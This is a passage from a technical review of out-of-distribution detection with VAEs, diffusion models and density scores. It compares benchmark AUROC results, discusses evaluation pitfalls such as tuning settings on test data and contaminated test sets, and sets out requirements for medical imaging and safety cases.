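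Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports of real datasets are disjoint, since even the slightest Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere. But positive density everywhere is not enough for the typical-set account to hold. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from every possible photograph by at least 18 levels per colour value on average. The Euclidean distance is then about 1,000 levels, and the noise lowers the log density at the house number by about 500,000 nats. The entropies of the two datasets differ by only a few thousand nats. In pixel coordinates, a perfect density would therefore still be far lower at the house number than at the photographs.

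A VAE with a Gaussian decoder has a positive density everywhere, so to detect unfamiliar images it would only need to give them a low enough density. Whether the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions strictly overlap therefore matters less than whether the familiar data include images close to the unfamiliar ones.

Whether a better density model would solve the problem depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector needs to catch. Zhang and colleagues' argument is strong for house numbers but much weaker for a slightly blurred photograph of a dog, because the familiar distribution probably includes slightly blurred dogs. If a detector has to detect that a camera has started to blur every picture, even a perfect model of the old photographs may not be enough, and the ratio becomes relevant. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different cases in mind.

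### When detection is learnable

Even if the supports are disjoint, a learner sees only a finite number of familiar examples. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study when that is enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, using only familiar examples, can with high probability bring its error as close as desired to the best possible. Uniform learnability requires the same number of examples to be enough for every distribution under consideration, while the weaker, non-uniform version allows the number to depend on the distribution.

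Disjoint supports are not enough for either version. Suppose all unfamiliar inputs equal one unknown value between 0 and 1, and familiar inputs can take any other value in that range. No finite sample of familiar inputs reveals the unknown value. A detector that accepts a value it has not seen may be accepting the unfamiliar one, but a detector that rejects every unseen value will reject almost all familiar inputs. This example disproves a 2022 conjecture that detection is uniformly learnable whenever perfect detection is possible and the candidate decision rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

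Further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniform version | Uniform version |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of known width between the supports | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar density smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Familiar region convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
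| Familiar region convex, with a density | Yes | No |

If a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm accepts any input closer to a training example than the width of the gap. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar density is smooth, it can't jump to zero, so high-density areas must lie some distance from the unfamiliar region. An algorithm can then use a version of Bishop's rule that comes with a guarantee, estimating the density and accepting only inputs where it is high enough.

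The guarantee may require an unrealistic amount of data. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes around ten examples in one dimension but around 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real datasets have helpful properties, but they leave studying that connection to future work.

### Density in a different representation

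Järve and colleagues proved that likelihood is optimal for uniformly distributed OOD inputs, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Density can be the right score, but a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates isn't uniform in another. For example, the best rule would flag small cubes if the anomalous cubes had uniformly distributed sides, but large ones if they had uniformly distributed volumes.

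Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation could always make OOD data uniform. Le Lan and Dinh describe how to construct one for positive densities on a convex region. Their construction requires knowing the OOD distribution, so choosing the coordinates requires the same information that was missing.

A good representation may still come closer to uniformity than pixels do. The classifier features on which Järve and colleagues trained their diffusion model came from just before the output layer of a ResNet-18. A method that follows a deterministic path from the features to Gaussian noise gave a log-likelihood instead of only a lower bound. They compared its AUROC on the OpenOOD tests with those of simpler scores on the same features:

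| Training data and test group | Diffusion log-likelihood | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the log-likelihood scored 0.933, compared with 0.064 for the pixel-based diffusion model that Kamkari and colleagues tested. The usual failure therefore disappears in this representation, at least when a classifier has learned to separate the familiar classes. The diffusion model also beat the single Gaussian on both CIFAR datasets, which supports the idea that better density estimation helps once the representation is suitable.

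On ImageNet-200, however, the diffusion model did worse than the Gaussian and was close to chance on the near group. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small for 200 classes or needed longer training. The diffusion model took almost 19 hours to train on a graphics card, while the Gaussian took under a minute on a laptop processor. Distance to the nearest neighbours, which doesn't use a trained density model, was better in every row.

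### Diffusion models as detectors

Diffusion models generate better images than ordinary VAEs, but their likelihoods do not reliably detect unfamiliar images either, so since 2023 researchers have mostly used other measurements. DDPM-OOD (2023) adds different amounts of noise to an image, has the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. LMD (2023) instead hides part of the image and has the model fill it in. DiffPath (2024) measures how fast the path between the image and pure noise changes and how sharply it bends.

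In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) add noise to an image and estimate how widely the possible originals vary in a few main directions. This variation reflects the model's uncertainty about the original image, and they expect it to be greater for unfamiliar images. They estimate it by making small changes to the noisy image and measuring how strongly the denoised result responds, because the variance of the possible originals is proportional to that response.

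Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, combine reconstruction error with a related measurement inside the network. They shift the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measure how strongly the features in one layer respond. To choose the layer without unfamiliar data, they test which one best separates familiar images from rotated or flipped copies. Their comparison of AUROC values includes:

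| Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 → CelebA | SVHN → CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| LMD | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.872 | 0.771 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
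| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

DUO has the highest average, and at 0.28 seconds per image it is more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. DUO also detected animal faces and microscope images almost perfectly with a model trained on 256 × 256 photographs of human faces. But every score in the table performs poorly on at least one pair, and DiffPath ranks most SVHN and CelebA pairs backwards.

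Javid and colleagues also show that reconstruction error can fail even for the best possible denoiser. They split the difference between the average errors on unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts:

difference in error = difference in unavoidable error + mismatch

The unavoidable error is the error that remains even with an ideal denoiser for the images in question. The mismatch is the extra error from using the denoiser for familiar images on unfamiliar ones, and it is never negative. If unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, their average error can still be lower than that of familiar images. Low entropy can outweigh the mismatch in a likelihood in much the same way. Shoushtari and colleagues had argued that the error must be higher on unfamiliar images, but their inequality compares two denoisers on the same images, not one denoiser on two kinds of image. The later paper,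 which Shoushtari co-wrote, corrects the claim.

In a simple case, familiar values are always −1 or +1 and the unfamiliar value is 0. Heavy noise makes −1 and +1 nearly indistinguishable, so the ideal denoiser outputs a value close to 0. Its squared error is then about 1 for familiar values and almost 0 for the unfamiliar one, which is the wrong order. With little noise, it recovers familiar values exactly but moves the unfamiliar one to −1 or +1, so the unfamiliar value correctly has the larger error. A perfect density model would identify 0 as unfamiliar at once, because the familiar density there is zero. The example is therefore evidence only against using reconstruction error as a score.

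## What a good test score can hide

Scores based on diffusion models, like those based on VAEs, do well on some dataset pairs and badly on others. A high AUROC therefore means little unless we know how the researchers chose the datasets, images and detector settings.

### Settings chosen with the unfamiliar data in hand

A researcher who already has the unfamiliar images can choose the settings that detect them best. Havtorn and colleagues state that they chose k, the number of replaced layers in their hierarchical score, this way for each unfamiliar dataset. With the three-layer VAE that Li and colleagues trained in 2022, changing k from 1 to 2 turned a weak detector of house numbers into a good one.

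In *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018) measured how much a VAE's results depend on this kind of tuning. They compared six methods on 35 datasets of ordinary measurements rather than images. The methods included a VAE that flags inputs by their reconstruction error and a nearest-neighbour detector that flags an input if its average distance to the closest training examples is large. The researchers tried up to 75 combinations of settings for the VAE and at most five for the nearest-neighbour detector.

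They then chose the settings in four ways, each with less information about the anomalies than the one before. The table gives each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best:

| How the settings were chosen | VAE | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC on the test set itself | 2.07 | 3.94 |
| Best AUROC on training data with some labelled anomalies added | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Most anomalies among the 5% highest scores in those data | 2.73 | 2.57 |
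| Most anomalies among the 1% highest scores in those data | 2.93 | 2.14 |

The last two rows represent an expert who has time to inspect only the most suspicious cases. Two ranks must differ by about 1.27 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the VAE's lead is significant only in the first row, where the settings were chosen using the test labels. Škvára and colleagues call choosing settings this way "obviously cheating". On a dataset of sonar echoes, the VAE's AUROC fell from 1.00 in the first row to 0.83 in the second, while the nearest-neighbour detector's fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

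These were simple VAEs from 2018, and nearest neighbours work less well on raw pixels than on short lists of measurements. Even so, the VAE was the most robust of the deep generative models tested. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about any method with many settings, including the more recent VAE scores.

### Repairs that damage what already worked

A method may fix the famous hard pairs and lose to plain likelihood on the easy ones. *Resultant* calls the missing property incremental effectiveness: a new score should always do at least as well as the likelihood. To measure it, the paper takes a score S that is higher for more familiar images and calculates

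G(S) = average S of familiar images − average S of unfamiliar images

A(S) = G(S) − G(log p)

The score is incrementally effective on a dataset pair if A(S) is at least zero. For the ratio log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is a background model, the log p terms cancel and leave

A = average log p₀ of unfamiliar images − average log p₀ of familiar images

The ratio therefore widens the gap when the background model gives the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the familiar ones, as it tends to when the unfamiliar images are simpler. If the familiar images are simpler, A is likely to be negative. The same argument applies to likelihood regret, with the likelihood after refitting in place of log p₀.

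A positive value of A does not guarantee better detection. If familiar images average 100 nats more than unfamiliar ones, doubling every log-likelihood gives A = 100 without changing how the images rank. AUROC values on both easy and hard pairs are better evidence.

The method in *Resultant* makes two corrections to the ELBO of a trained VAE. It first replaces the prior in the KL term with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, so that a code gets credit only for resembling those of familiar images. It then adds a term for complexity. Singular value decomposition writes an image as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance, and the method counts how many patterns, n, the image needs to reach a set accuracy. With a reference count n₀ taken from the training data, the complexity term is proportional to

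C(x) = n/n₀ if n is below n₀, and 2 − n/n₀ otherwise

If n₀ is 20, an image that needs 10 patterns and one that needs 30 both get 0.5, while one that needs 20 gets 1. Images that are too simple or too complex therefore look less familiar, whereas subtracting a compressed file length makes complex images look more familiar. The method scales the term so that familiar images score about zero on average.

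The paper compares this score with earlier ones, using five training runs. The AUROC values include:

| Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST → MNIST | MNIST → FashionMNIST | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.999 | 0.235 | 0.999 | 0.278 | 0.572 |
| Hierarchical ratio | 0.891 | 0.642 | 0.984 | 0.805 | 0.401 | 0.671 |
| Adaptive hierarchical ratio | 0.942 | 0.347 | 0.980 | 0.830 | 0.580 | 0.721 |
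| Background ratio | 0.298 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.678 | 0.703 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.705 | 0.616 |
| File length (PNG) | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.759 | 0.507 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.999 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| *Resultant* | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.756 | 0.712 |

The adaptive hierarchical ratio is among the best scores when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, but it ranks most pairs in the wrong order when the datasets are swapped. Only the new score does at least as well as the likelihood in every column.

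The comparison may be unfair to the hierarchical ratio. Its figures in the first and third columns match the best that Havtorn and colleagues published, which came from two different models. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, they reported 0.939, far above the 0.642 given here.

A score can also match or beat the likelihood on every test and still detect poorly where the likelihood is poor. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the new score raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.818 against textures, but only from 0.531 to 0.630 against one collection of scenes and from 0.395 to 0.530 against traffic signs.

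### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test set

The labels in a test can be wrong too. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen datasets that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers. They looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which should not be there. The share of images that contained one was:

| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
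|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks use versions of SSB-hard and Textures. Some images in out-of-distribution test sets show things that belong to ImageNet categories. Sometimes this is because the categories overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases only the individual picture is at fault. For example, a photograph in the "striped" category of Textures may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet category.

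Even a perfect detector would do badly if many of the supposedly unfamiliar test images were really familiar. If 57% were, and the detector scored them like any other familiar image, its AUROC would be 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.715. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept about 54% of the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

The errors can also give the worse detector a better score. In one example, a strong classifier recognised the oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker classifier mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the simplest baseline and by 33.2 points for a method based on distances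 between features.

The paper that introduced the NINCO test set ("No ImageNet Class Objects") concludes that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would have to do the same job as the detectors being tested. The researchers checked NINCO's images this way and sorted them into 64 classes so that an average can't hide a particular weakness. The detector with the best average still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

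This audit covers classifiers, but tests of VAEs against collections of scenes need the same check, because photographs of streets and harbours may contain cars and ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Testing a VAE trained without labels is also harder, because it may reasonably flag a familiar object in an unusual setting as unfamiliar.

### Outliers found by searching

A test set contains only a small sample of the unfamiliar images that could occur. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for harder ones. They varied the colours, position or shape of images in a standard test set, or generated new images of the same kind, each time looking for the version that the detector rated as most familiar. A darkened house number is still a house number, so a detector for CIFAR-10 photographs should still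 reject it.

Many detectors with an AUROC above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN performed poorly when a search altered the images. When the search could change only brightness, contrast and colour, one detector fell from 0.993 to 0.484, while another fell from 0.998 to 0.992. The standard test did not reveal this difference because both detectors scored close to its maximum.

The search finds the worst case for each image, so these figures don't predict how often a detector would fail on ordinary inputs. They show how much a near-perfect score depends on which images are in the test set. Yoon and colleagues did not test a VAE. The ordinary autoencoder they tested had an AUROC of only 0.080 on the original images, and the search over colours lowered it to 0.000.

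### Controls for a careful test

Some of these problems are cheap to check for:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Compare training images with held-out images from the same dataset; the AUROC should be near 0.5 | The score recognises only the images the model was trained on |
| Swap the familiar and unfamiliar datasets | The method works only when the unfamiliar images are simpler, or only when they are more complex |
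| Add images of a single shade and of random noise | Very simple or very complex inputs escape detection |
| Change the brightness and contrast of the images | The score mainly measures light and dark |
| Train with several random seeds | The result comes from one lucky training run |
| Run a very simple detector on the same data | The task is so easy that it reveals little about the model |

The first control can apply to the data as well as the score. *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) compares the brightness of normal brain scans in the training and test sets, because brightness is the main sign of an abnormality in such scans. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, and finds no evidence of a difference (p = 0.54). But a high p-value can't prove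 that the two sets match, since a test on a small sample may miss a real difference.

Havtorn and colleagues inverted the brightness of two greyscale datasets, one of toy photographs and one of handwritten characters, because the originals are mostly white and would have been artificially easy for their FashionMNIST model to detect.

Bitterwolf and colleagues turn the control with artificial images into 17 "unit tests", including plain black, white and grey pictures. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images while accepting 95% of familiar ones. They report the number of failures separately because an average over many datasets would hide them. Three feature-based methods that did well on natural photographs each failed several of these tests with at least 21 of the 26 classifiers tried. With one classifier, a method based on distances between features accepted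 every black, white and grey image, which a blocked or broken camera could produce. The VAE likelihood in *Resultant* also did poorly on images of a single shade, with an AUROC close to 0 when the training data were CIFAR-10.

Training the model with several seeds is necessary because a large test set only reduces the error from sampling images. With 10,000 images in each group, that error is about 0.002 for an AUROC of 0.9. This figure doesn't include the effect of different starting weights, which could be much larger.

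### Tests on medical scans

Medical imaging has some of the strictest tests. The Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge, which Zimmerer, Full and colleagues (2022), in *MOOD 2020*, describe, prevents tuning on the unfamiliar data by keeping the test scans secret. Participants submit their program, and the organisers run it. The first challenge had two parts:

| | Brain (MRI) | Abdomen (CT) |
|---|---|---|
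| Training scans | 800 | 550 |
| Test scans, one score per scan | 688 | 599 |
| Test scans, one score per pixel | 542 | 358 |

The training scans showed no apparent abnormality beyond common variations. Some of the abnormal test scans showed rare medical conditions, but the organisers made most by altering normal scans, for example by adding a tumour, blurring the whole scan or leaving out slices. They chose the types of change in advance but did not reveal the details. Every method's performance varied greatly between types of anomaly, and Zimmerer and colleagues found it hard to recommend any method for clinical practice.

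Methods that train a network to find artificial anomalies won the MOOD challenge in 2020 and 2021, and *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes another that won in 2022. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that autoencoders, the family that includes VAEs, gave only mediocre results. The winning methods may have an advantage because most of the challenge's test anomalies are artificial too.

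Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, therefore built a benchmark around changes that occur in hospitals. The two familiar datasets are 883 chest CT scans with lung nodules and 239 brain MRI scans with a type of benign tumour. The unfamiliar scans come from other scanners, patients with other conditions or another part of the body. Six of the 13 tests use artificial faults, such as the blur a moving patient causes.

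They compared six detectors by the share of unfamiliar scans that each accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would give 0.95:

| Detector | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Methods not designed for segmentation | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Two methods designed for segmentation | 0.31 and 0.38 |
| Brightness histogram | 0.25 |

The last row is their own simple baseline. It counts the points in a scan at each brightness level, reduces the counts to a few numbers, and measures how far these lie from those of the training scans. It needs almost no computing time and uses no anatomical information, yet it had the lowest average and made no errors on several of the tests. Many changes of scanner or patient group therefore change the overall brightness in ways that deep networks tend to miss. Contrast stretching, which helped VAEs on photographs, could remove part of this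 signal.

Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded autoencoders and other reconstruction methods, citing their poor results in the MOOD challenge and elsewhere. The benchmark therefore includes no direct result for a VAE, but any VAE proposed for such scans should first outperform the histogram.

A density model can also look better than it is on medical data. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a flow to the internal features of a classifier for three-dimensional scans. On a collection of varied medical datasets, the flow had the best AUROC of the methods compared, 0.846, but its FPR95 was 0.677. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified about two thirds of the other. The classifier's highest class probability, used as a score, did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.466, yet its AUPRC was 0.929 with unfamiliar scans as the positive class. That can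 happen when unfamiliar scans make up the great majority of the test set.

Even a correct AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector makes the rest of the system safer. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* tests this with a network that estimates the distance between a surgical instrument and the retina. The detector discards scans that look corrupted, and the paper measures the network's average error on the remaining scans. As the share of corrupted scans rose, the error stayed almost constant with the best detector, but with Glow's likelihood it was larger than with no detector.

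A detector can raise the share of corrupted scans in a dataset by discarding good ones. If 30 of 100 scans are corrupted and the detector discards 30 good ones, the corrupted share rises from 30% to 43%.

The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* finds that researchers still evaluate most such systems mainly in research settings. It adds that reconstruction error has no natural connection to lesion type, so a doctor can't read a high error as a sign of serious disease.

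### What a detector must show before deployment

According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers building vehicles, medical robots and other systems that can cause harm need a safety case as well as a test score. A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. To write one, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to avoid contributing to them.

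Since no score can detect every kind of unfamiliar input, a requirement for a detector has to specify the kinds that matter. For a car's camera, the requirement might state how often and how quickly the detector must recognise dense fog, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour at ten images per second.

The environment a system is stated to work in is called its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to separate three kinds of failure. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside its domain. It may meet a rare European sign, which lies inside the domain but appears too few times in the training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. A standard test with a second dataset mostly resembles the case of the Chinese sign.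 Low likelihood might also reveal the rare European sign, but that would need a separate test.

Before deployment, independent testers have to verify the model using data that the developers did not have during training. For a detector, this means that nobody can use the final test data to choose k or any other setting. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of foggy images, the testers would need about 300 independent examples, and the detector would have to catch all of them. The result would hold only for the kind of fog in those examples.

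Developers also need to plan what the system does immediately after each alarm, how they will assess the cause, and how they will correct it. A car might slow down or hand control to its driver. A worn camera mounting or a change in the weather can make the assumptions behind the safety case false, so the system has to keep checking them after deployment and record every violation.
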